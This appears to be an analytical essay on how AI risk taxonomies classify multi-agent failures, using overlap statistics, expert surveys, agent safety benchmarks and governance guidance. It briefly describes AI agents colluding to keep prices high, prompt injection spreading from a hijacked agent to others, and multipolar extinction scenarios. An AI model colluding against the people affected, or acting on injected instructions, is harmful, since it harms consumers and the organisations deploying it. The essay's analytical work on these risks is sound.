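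The agreement figure that Slattery and colleagues report for choosing documents has the same problem. Two people agreed on 21 of 23 search results, but the team screened 7,945 records and read only 91 in full, and two people who rejected every record without reading it would have agreed on all 23.

A study of the multi-agent heading would need a targeted sample, because only about 3% of the repository's risks are under that heading and 100 random entries would include about three. The researchers could add entries from other headings where multi-agent failures are likely to have been filed, such as "Lack of capability or robustness". They should then publish all four numbers in the table as well as kappa, because kappa depends on how common a label is in the sample.

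If coders can give an entry several labels, they can calculate kappa separately for each heading, since each heading is then a yes-or-no question. A low kappa for a heading would show that its definition needs rewriting.

### Scores from the repository's own codes

The Jaccard index of two catalogues is the number of headings they share divided by the number of distinct headings in the two combined. It is 0 if they share no headings and 1 if their headings are identical.

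In the repository, Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy covers 18 subdomains and the one by Gipiškis and colleagues covers 20, with 16 in common. The other two in the first taxonomy are AI welfare and the loss of a shared sense of reality, and the other four in the second are toxic content, privacy, false information and fraud. Together they cover 22 subdomains, so the index is 16/22, or 0.73.

This overlap is weak evidence of agreement, because two lists this long must share at least 14 of the 24 available subdomains. Two random selections of the same lengths would share 15 on average, and at least 16 about a quarter of the time.

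The table compares four pairs of documents in this way, using the codes that Slattery and colleagues published.

| Documents | Subdomains in each | Shared | Jaccard index | Average number shared if picked at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2024 and 2025 editions | 11 and 11 | 10 | 10/12 = 0.83 | 5.0 |
| Uuk and colleagues; Gipiškis and colleagues | 18 and 20 | 16 | 16/22 = 0.73 | 15.0 |
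| Uuk and colleagues; Tse (2025) | 18 and 9 | 9 | 9/18 = 0.50 | 6.8 |
| Uuk and colleagues; Hammond and colleagues | 18 and 1 | 1 | 1/18 = 0.06 | 0.8 |

The top two scores are close. One belongs to the two editions of the International AI Safety Report, which share twice as many subdomains as chance would produce, as we would expect from successive versions of one report. The other belongs to the Uuk and Gipiškis catalogues, but they share barely more than chance would produce.

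The table's random-picking baseline is also usually lower than a realistic one, because some subdomains are far more popular than others. About 63% of the repository's documents cover unfair discrimination, while 3% cover AI welfare. Two authors who had never read each other's work would both be likely to include discrimination.

The score of 0.06 is misleading in the other direction because it makes the report by Hammond and colleagues look almost unrelated to Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy. The report's only subdomain is also one of the taxonomy's 18, so the score is 1/18, the highest possible for lists of those lengths.

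A second measure, the overlap coefficient, corrects for this by dividing the number of shared headings by the length of the shorter list. It is 1.00 (1/1) for Hammond and Uuk, and 0.89 (16/18) for Uuk and Gipiškis. It has the opposite weakness, because a list whose only heading is a very common one will get a perfect score against almost any long list. Reporting both numbers with the length of each list gives readers enough to judge the overlap.

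### The same documents at another level of detail

The Jaccard index for Uuk and Gipiškis is 0.73 when calculated by subdomain but 1.00 when calculated by domain, because each covers all seven of the repository's domains.

Comparing documents by individual risk would almost certainly give an even lower overlap score, because two documents both count as covering "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" even if one discusses only malware and the other only autonomous drones. They also count equally if one has a single entry in that category and the other has twenty.

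The right unit depends on the purpose. A company checking its design review for large gaps could reasonably use subdomains. An auditor removing duplicates needs to compare individual risks, because an entry about drones doesn't duplicate one about malware, even if both fall under the same subdomain. In either case, an overlap score means very little unless its unit is stated.

### What more than one label would change

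Many of the risks in Hammond and colleagues' report would also fit subdomains other than the one the repository assigns them. Two coders could relabel the report's 33 instances, giving each one every label that fits.

The next table shows what they might find. It is an illustration rather than a published result, and another reader could choose differently.

| Subdomain | Material that could earn the label | Also covered by Uuk and colleagues? |
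|---|---|---|
| 7.6, multi-agent risks | All 33 instances | Yes |
| 2.2, AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | Security failures that cascade between agents | Yes |
| 3.2, pollution of the information ecosystem | Moderation bots that together shift users' political views | Yes |
| 4.2, cyberattacks and weapons | Military escalation between AI systems | Yes |
| 4.3, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Extortion, since the definition includes blackmail | No |
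| 7.1, AI pursuing its own goals | Goals that only the group has | Yes |
| 7.2, dangerous capabilities | Capabilities that only the group has | Yes |
| 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | Similar agents that fail on the same inputs | Yes |

The report would then cover eight subdomains, seven of which are also in Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy. Together the two documents would cover 19, so the index would be 7/19, or 0.37, about six times the original score. The index with Gipiškis and colleagues would rise from 0.05 to 0.33, and both increases would occur without any change to the documents' text.

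A single coding decision can change these figures. If the coders also put error propagation under "False or misleading information", which Uuk and colleagues do not cover, the index with Uuk would fall to 7/20, or 0.35. Shorter lists are even more sensitive. In the repository's coding, *TASRA*, the taxonomy by Critch and Russell, has four subdomains and shares none with Hammond and colleagues' report. If a coder gave *TASRA*'s story of automated companies a second label for multi-agent risk and kept Hammond and colleagues' single label, the index would rise from 0 to 1/5, or 0.20.

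A fair comparison would also need to recode both documents in a pair. Uuk and colleagues' entries might gain labels too, which could raise or lower the index. In the illustration, it would rise to 8/19 (0.42) if they gained only the fraud label, or fall to 7/22 (0.32) if they instead gained three labels that Hammond and colleagues' report lacks.

### Does the 7% figure show neglect?

Slattery and colleagues report that only 7% of the documents in their repository include multi-agent risks, and suggest that future frameworks may benefit from giving these risks more attention. People could easily quote the 7% as proof that the field neglects them.

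The figure comes from five of the 72 documents that had risks the team could code. Few general taxonomies contain an entry that fits best under the heading "Multi-agent risks", so someone who picked a general taxonomy as a checklist would probably not find such an entry in it.

But the other 67 documents may describe multi-agent failures that coders filed under different headings, especially if they were added to the repository before this heading existed. If one in ten of them did, the figure would rise from 7% to about 17%. Two people could check all 67 documents.

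The 7% is a share of documents, but multi-agent risks look much less unusual when counted as a share of all the risks in the database.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | 3% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 1% |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |

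Multi-agent risks appear in fewer documents than any other subject except AI welfare. But they make up as large a share of the listed risks as false information does, and a larger share than competitive dynamics, which appear in three times as many documents. Most of the multi-agent entries probably come from Hammond and colleagues' report, so the subject seems to be missing from most general lists but covered in detail in a few places.

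Neither percentage alone shows that a risk is neglected. A neglected risk is one that gets less attention than it deserves, and the repository has no information about how likely or severe each risk is.

### What the experts were most worried about

Some of the same researchers have since surveyed 272 experts about the severity of risks in the repository's 24 subdomains (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*). The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

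For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that the risk might cause over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to society on a similar scale. The experts considered one scenario in which organisations and governments carried on as usual and another in which they made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

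Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nothing changed. The five with the highest average severity were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, and false information. Multi-agent risks were not among these five, or among the five that experts most often chose when Saeri and colleagues asked for their top three concerns.

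In the scenario with practical efforts, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks and above 10% for only five. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so the average estimate for them must be between about 5% and 10%.

This gives modest support to the claim of neglect. A danger with at least a one-in-twenty chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even after practical efforts to prevent it, would deserve a place in more than 7% of general taxonomies. But Saeri and colleagues warn that the survey's percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it. The experts also gave similarly high estimates to risks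 that most taxonomies already cover, so multi-agent risk does not stand out in the survey as the obvious gap.

Each estimate came from 34 to 163 experts, depending on the risk. They finished their ratings about eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, and some might answer differently now.

The experts surveyed also disagreed about who is responsible for a risk, and more evidence would not settle this. Saeri and colleagues say the disagreement is largely about values. Their example is whether companies that provide computing power and data should be held responsible for multi-agent risks, which depends on how much someone blames distant causes compared with immediate ones.

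### One catastrophe under several headings

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their risks overlap or interact, although the taxonomy "forced distinct labels". Because of this overlap, an expert who rates several headings in their survey can imagine the same catastrophe each time, whereas a repository coder who can use only one heading per risk may leave the risk out of others that also fit.

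In the scenario where nothing changes, the two risks with the highest estimates were dangerous capabilities, which experts gave a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and weapons and cyberattacks, which they gave a 21.0% chance. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both.

If every catastrophe under weapons and cyberattacks also counted as one under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 21.5%. If the two kinds were independent, it would be about 38%, and if they could never happen together, it would be 42.5%. We can't determine from the survey which figure is closest, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask about combinations. They also warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated.

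Multi-agent risks raise the same difficulty. An expert who pictured a swarm of agents shutting down a power grid could have counted that event under multi-agent risks, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. In a future survey, experts could briefly describe the catastrophe behind each estimate, and coders could apply the test of sameness to the descriptions to find out how many distinct disasters the experts had in mind.

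Another survey suggests more interest in the subject. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists which areas of research on AI reliability and security were most promising, scoring each by importance multiplied by tractability, out of a maximum of 25. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked highly. The area could still be neglected, since experts may favour it partly because few people work on it. Some of the leading scores appear to come from only four people, so small differences between areas mean little.

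### Counting incidents and laws

The MIT AI Risk Initiative maintains two other collections that could be used to test the claim. Its AI Incident Tracker classifies reports of actual harm, and its AI Governance Map sorts laws and policy documents by the risks they address. The initiative's guide to them gives no count of multi-agent risks for either.

Each count would measure something different. A low incident count might mean that multi-agent failures are rare, that nobody reports them, or that early news coverage mentioned only one agent, as some coverage did after the Hugging Face attack. A low number of laws might mean that legislators have overlooked the problem, or that they wrote rules about the harm, whatever its cause.

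Agreement between the counts would also be weaker evidence than it seems, because the repository, the survey, the tracker and the map all use the same family of risk categories. If the definition of multi-agent risk leads people to file multi-agent failures under another heading, counts could be low in both the repository and the tracker. A more independent check would be to go back to the original documents and incident reports and judge only whether the harm depended on agents affecting one another.

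The initiative has also built a prototype, the AI Risk Navigator, that connects its collections through a shared structure. This makes it easier to look up one heading in all of them, but it does not solve the problem of the shared categories.

### Do tests of AI agents agree with one another?

Risk categories also shape how developers test their systems. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, for whether AI agents behave safely. It sorts what they cover into ten risk categories, including multi-agent risk.

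They then ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks and compared the rankings. If the benchmarks all measured a single quality, "safety", a model that did well on one should usually do well on the others. They measured this with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have almost nothing in common. The result was 0.10, lower than the 0.25 that four unrelated rankings would average. The data therefore provide no evidence that the benchmarks rank models similarly on safety.

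With only 12 models and four rankings, W would have to reach about 0.45 before we could confidently rule out chance, so the test could have missed weaker agreement. The benchmarks also covered three different dangers: carrying out harmful requests, obeying instructions hidden in data, and pursuing a goal in ways that break implicit rules. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests and bad at spotting hidden instructions, so two rankings could differ and both be correct. Researchers would need to compare several benchmarks for the same danger to find out whether those agree.

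The result shows why a company should not treat a good score under one heading as evidence about another. But none of the three dangers was multi-agent risk, so it does not show whether tests of interacting agents would agree.

Li and colleagues also found that counting which categories a benchmark covers often overstates how thoroughly it tests them. The 7% figure has a similar limitation, because a brief entry and a detailed analysis each count as one document covering the subject.

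Their ten categories also overlap. The multi-agent category includes agents that share sensitive information between contexts that should be separate, and the privacy category includes information from one user's session becoming accessible in another. As with "context leakage" in Gradient Institute's 2026 report, such a leak involves several agents only if one passes the information to another. Both descriptions then fit, and by the test of sameness they describe one failure.

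Li and colleagues also count a hijacked agent's messages as prompt injection when they contain hidden instructions for other agents, although the attack needs a second agent to spread this way. They say they classify some harms by root cause rather than by surface behaviour, which may explain the choice. A developer who looked only at the benchmarks listed under multi-agent risk could therefore miss a test for one of the clearest multi-agent attacks.

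## Is multi-agent failure a category of risk or a factor that worsens other risks?

Li and colleagues give multi-agent risk its own category, which includes hazards that are "entirely absent when agents operate individually", but they file prompt injection that spreads between agents elsewhere. Both choices are reasonable, because an attacker can hijack a single agent with hidden instructions, and the links between agents only add more victims.

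Catalogue designers must decide whether to give each failure between agents its own heading, as a category of risk, or only a note beside existing headings, such as fraud or service outages, as a factor that worsens those risks.

### Who takes which side

Most writers show their position by how they classify failures. Slattery and colleagues have a heading for multi-agent risks, and Hammond and colleagues wrote a report about them. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a list for people who audit AI systems, has a category for AI agents. One of its two sub-groups, "Multi-agent Integrity", covers emergent behaviour, coordination failure, conflicting objectives and cascading failure.

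Some catalogues do not give multi-agent failure its own category. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes each risk along several dimensions, including "polarity", which records whether the risk comes from a single agent or several. Uuk and colleagues have no category for interaction between AI systems, and the EU's Code of Practice treats a tendency to collude as a source of risk. Bengio and colleagues are harder to place, because they treat multi-agent failure as one kind of unreliability.

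OWASP's security list gives cascading failures their own heading, but the entry describes something closer to a factor that worsens other risks. According to *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a guide to the list by the security company Adversa AI, the entry concerns "the propagation and amplification of faults rather than their origin". The original fault therefore belongs under another heading.

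The two sides disagree more about how to classify multi-agent failures than about the facts. *Dimensional Characterization*, for instance, accepts that in some multi-agent cases nobody can trace the harm to a single agent.

### Harm without a faulty agent

The best reason to have a separate category is that agents can cause harm together even when each one works as intended. If two rival petrol stations used pricing agents, an auditor who tested either agent would find that it raised its owner's profits, but drivers would still pay too much. Reid and colleagues argue in their 2026 report that such failures cannot be divided among individual agents, so organisations have to govern the whole system.

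Andrew Critch, who co-wrote *TASRA*, takes the argument to its extreme in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. He tells several stories in which AI leads to human extinction without any single person or machine causing it. The stories show that the idea is coherent, but they are not evidence of how likely it is.

Developers can test agents together even if a catalogue has no separate heading for multi-agent failures. A team responsible for market damage, for example, could put two pricing agents in a simulated market and watch the price. But the team would first have to suspect that the agents' interaction could raise prices, and a catalogue entry that mentions only high prices gives it little reason to.

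Another reply is that if every AI system reliably did what its user wanted, people could ask their systems to work out how to cooperate. That might help with the restaurant assistants that book every table in town, but not with collusion, where the agents' cooperation causes the harm.

In the market experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, enforced penalties worked better than a written ban. They conclude that controlling groups of agents may be partly a matter of designing institutions. The experiment covered only one simulated market, but it supports looking beyond individual agents, because a developer who checked each agent separately would have had no reason to try enforced penalties.

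### Does a heading bring tests, money and owners?

Supporters of a separate category also expect a heading to attract attention. Because its taxonomy had a category for AI agents, the Eticas team could see a gap when it compared the taxonomy with other frameworks. It found strong matches for that category only in documents from 2025 and 2026, and few matches elsewhere.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) finds a similar gap in legislation. The EU AI Act calls for a taxonomy of systemic risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, but no EU instrument requires one for multi-agent systems, where risks can cascade even if every component follows the rules. The study also predicts that the technical standards supporting the Act will not cover miscoordination, conflict or collusion.

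Giving multi-agent failure its own category does not give anyone the power to fix it. If two companies' agents push up a price together, for example, neither company can fix the problem alone. Thin coverage of multi-agent failures is also weak evidence of neglect when some frameworks list the same failures under reliability or security.

Making multi-agent failure a separate category can leave nobody managing a risk that one team used to handle. Suppose a bank has a fraud team and then appoints a team for multi-agent risks. A criminal persuades the bank's AI customer-service agent to request a refund, and the payments agent pays it. The fraud team considers this a multi-agent failure and the new team considers it fraud, so neither investigates.

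Reid and colleagues recommend naming someone responsible for each agent and for the business process it carries out. That would solve the bank's problem, because somebody is already responsible for refunds, but not the petrol stations' problem, because each owner can be responsible for one agent and neither is responsible for the price that results from both.

The benefit of a dedicated team also depends on how many agents interact. Reid and colleagues consulted some companies in 2026 and found that few deliberately connected their agents. Customer-service systems often pass a query from one agent to the next with its full context, which makes misunderstanding unlikely. Such companies may not need a separate team yet.

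Employees' agents may already affect one another through shared documents, calendars and code. Nobody planned these agents as a multi-agent system, so probably nobody has assessed them as one. A checklist heading for multi-agent failure would at least prompt someone to ask about them.

### How adding up headings overstates a total

Some people see interaction between agents as a factor that worsens other risks. They argue that catalogues already list the resulting harms, so a separate heading for multi-agent failure would count some of them twice.

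Suppose a manufacturer estimates a 6% chance that its factory will stop for a week next year. That figure includes a 2% chance of a stoppage caused by errors that spread between its agents. The company's list of risks also has an entry for multi-agent failure, with a 2% chance, which refers to the same stoppages. Adding the two entries gives 8%, but the correct calculation subtracts the overlap:

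P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 6% + 2% − 2% = 6%

If a stoppage costs €3 million, the company would put its expected loss at €240,000 instead of €180,000.

The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Whoever estimates stoppages might leave out those caused by agents, assuming that the multi-agent entry covers them. If the person responsible for that entry also leaves them out, assuming that the stoppage estimate covers them, the total falls to 4%.

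The error grows with the number of headings. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought 18 risks were each at least 10% likely to cause a catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance, adding them would give an impossible 180%. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If all 18 headings described the same catastrophe, the chance would be 10%.

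The overlap between headings is a good reason not to add them up. It only weakly supports removing the multi-agent heading, because dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks would still overlap without it.

### What would remain if the agents stopped interacting?

In weighing both sides' arguments, it helps to ask how much of the harm would remain if the agents no longer affected one another. If none would remain, the failure needs interaction, but if some would, interaction only makes the harm larger.

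A multi-agent system is better compared with a single agent that does all the planning than with the same agents disconnected. In the example of the manufacturer whose forecasting agent misread 10,500 units as 105,000, a single agent could misread the same chart and order the same materials. Cutting the links between agents would prevent the excessive orders, but it would also prevent the necessary ones, because the procurement agent would receive no forecast.

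For agents with different owners, holding one agent's behaviour fixed makes more sense. In the example of the two cooking-oil suppliers, a supplier whose rival always charged €46 would lose every customer by charging €50. The €50 price lasts only if both agents respond to each other.

The table applies the test to six failures.

| Failure | What would remain without interaction | Role of interaction |
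|---|---|---|
| Two sellers' agents keep the price of oil high | Nothing, because neither could profit from a high price alone | Necessary |
| Two self-driving cars follow different rules and block an ambulance | Nothing, because each rule works when every car follows it | Necessary |
| Agents share details that are harmless separately but together reveal a secret | Nothing, unless one agent already has all the details | Usually necessary |
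| A misread sales chart leads to excessive orders | Most of the harm, because a single planning agent could make the same orders | Makes it larger |
| A malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent | One hijacked agent | Makes it larger |
| Five fraud detectors built on one model miss the same fraud | All of it, because each would miss the fraud alone | None |

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues mention research on cases where details from different agents combine to reveal private information. For example, one agent might reveal that someone in a team is on medical leave, and another might share a rota that shows who is away. Anyone who receives both messages can work out who is ill. If one agent had access to both facts, the same failure could happen without any interaction between agents.

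The driving experiment by Hammond and colleagues does not directly measure what interaction adds, because its lower failure rate came from pairs of models that had not learned conflicting rules, not from cars driving alone. The claim that interaction was necessary in that case rests on the logic of the two rules.

The test works better on individual cases than on headings. The misread sales chart and the misread oil price are both cascades, but the test classifies them differently. A catering agent working alone would have followed its rule to ask a buyer about the odd price, while the manufacturer's agents had no such rule. "Cascading failures" as a whole therefore can't be classified as either a category of risk or a factor that worsens other risks.

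In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues say that interaction between agents creates some new failures and makes existing ones more or less likely. When they match six failure modes to typical arrangements of agents, they mark a single agent as exposed to only one, cascading reliability failures. In their 2026 report, they say that many, but not all, of the failures they describe spread or enlarge single-agent failures.

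Interaction between agents can also prevent harm. Reid and colleagues note that several agents voting on an answer may correct one another's mistakes. In that case, stopping the interaction would increase the harm. A catalogue can record this more easily by treating interaction as a factor, which can make harm more or less likely, than by treating it as a category of harm.

A failure in a multi-agent system may also have little to do with interaction between agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe a dataset of more than 1,600 records from seven software frameworks for building such systems. Its creators sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups. One group covers agents that work badly together. The other two cover problems that can also affect a single agent: poor design and specification, and failures to check the work or stop at the right time.

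Some multi-agent failures are best classed as a category of risk, and others as existing risks made worse. Collusion in markets and clashing conventions need a heading of their own, because tests of individual agents would miss them. For a spreading attack or a misread forecast, a note about interaction beside the existing heading would be enough. Hammond and colleagues include both kinds in their report.

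### Three ways to record one cascade

A catalogue based on this answer still needs a way to record failures that fit two headings. The manufacturer's cascade illustrates how three possible methods would work.

#### Primary and secondary labels

A coder could give the cascade the primary label "Lack of capability or robustness", for the misread chart, and the secondary label "Multi-agent risks", for the way the error spread. Totals would include only primary labels, so the cascade would count once, but readers could find it by searching for either label.

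This would be the easiest method to add to the MIT repository. The main drawback is the extra coding. Two people who each spent three minutes on every entry would need about 170 hours in total to label all 1,725. They would also disagree about some primary labels, and the totals would depend on how they settled those disagreements. The labels would not show how the two headings are related, so a reader could not tell that the misreading came before the spread.

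#### Separate fields for cause, mechanism and harm

*AgentDoG* (2026), a system for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by agents, uses three separate fields: risk source, failure mode and real-world harm. The paper criticises older taxonomies that mix different criteria in one flat list, which produces overlapping labels.

For the manufacturer, the fields might contain:

- Cause: the forecasting agent misread a chart.
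- Mechanism: the other agents accepted its forecast without checking it.
- Harm: the company committed millions to materials, labour and transport for 94,500 units it did not need.

The cascade now has one entry, and a user can search for every failure with the same mechanism, whatever harm it caused. It is also easier to test whether two entries describe the same failure, especially if the catalogue adds a field for the actors.

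However, coders have to make three decisions instead of one, and many published entries do not contain enough information to fill every field. An entry labelled only "market instability" might describe a mechanism or a harm. Long causal chains are also difficult to code, because each harm can cause the next. If the unnecessary spending later bankrupted a supplier, the coder would have to decide where the entry should stop.

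A version that takes less work would add one field to record whether the harm requires interaction between agents, grows with it, or does not depend on it. *Dimensional Characterization* already has a simpler field of this kind, with the values "single agent" and "multi-agent".

#### A bow-tie diagram

Safety engineers use bow-tie diagrams to show how several causes can lead to one event, which can then have several consequences. The causes are on the left, the event is in the middle and the consequences are on the right. Measures that could prevent the event are between the causes and the event, and measures that could limit the damage are between the event and the consequences.

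For the manufacturer, the event in the middle is a set of orders based on the wrong forecast. The misread chart and the agents' habit of accepting one another's figures go on the left. The rush fees, the overtime, and the trucks and warehouses booked unnecessarily go on the right. A rule that a person must approve unusually large orders also belongs on the left, and an option to cancel orders cheaply belongs on the right.

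The causal diagram in Reid and colleagues' 2026 report has a similar structure. It runs from risk factors to a failure mode and then to consequences, with prevention controls before the failure and recovery controls after it. Both kinds of control depend on foundational controls, such as a log showing where each figure came from. Assurance activities check that the controls work. For instance, the manufacturer could plant a false forecast and see whether the approval rule stops it.

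A bow-tie is the most useful of the three methods for preventing a failure, because it shows where each remedy would act. It also takes the most work, because people who know the system have to draw each diagram. The method would therefore suit a company with a few important systems better than a database of 1,725 entries. Two teams could also draw the same cascade twice by putting different events in the middle. Feedback loops fit the diagram poorly, because in a market crash each fall in price is both a consequence of earlier sales and a cause of later ones.

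### What current guidance asks companies to do

Guidance for companies increasingly treats interaction between agents as a separate concern. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. The report's principle on multi-agent stability covers failures that come from interaction itself, such as coordination failures, feedback loops and cascades, rather than from any one agent or an outside attack.

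The companion report divides the work among those involved:

- Developers set rules for how agents delegate tasks and share information, and examine how errors could spread, build up or affect several agents at once.
- Deployers, the organisations that put the agents to use, keep within those rules and test how the agents behave together, even if each has passed its own safety tests.
- Both share responsibility for controls that cover the whole system, and for tests across deployments that use the same models, tools or infrastructure.

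This assigns responsibility for the principle to some parties, which a catalogue heading alone does not do. But the companion report also acknowledges that no single party can implement every necessary control.

According to Casper and Mindermann, several public bodies take a similar approach. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats multi-agent threats as a distinct area of risk in a request for information on agent security. A research report from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a threat category that includes the spread of hallucinations, deadlock between agents and overloaded resources. Singapore's framework for AI agents warns of unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects. All three documents flag interaction between agents as a concern, but none settles whether it is a kind of harm or a cause of harm.

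Many of the practical measures would be the same in either case. Anthropic's software for managing agents limits how many can run at once and how far they can pass tasks down a chain. Tencent Cloud runs each agent on its own operating-system kernel, so that a failure in one cannot spread to others on the same machine. OWASP recommends limiting in advance how much damage a failure can do. All three reduce how much interaction worsens an existing fault, so they would help most in the cases in the table where interaction makes the harm larger.

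They would help less when interaction is necessary and every agent works properly. The companion report mentions collusion but does not address agents that effectively pursue misaligned goals while working exactly as their engineers intended. It also says that a company could follow all ten principles and still leave risks to people who have no part in running the agents. Drivers who overpay at two petrol stations are among these people, so a company could meet the principle on multi-agent stability without protecting them.
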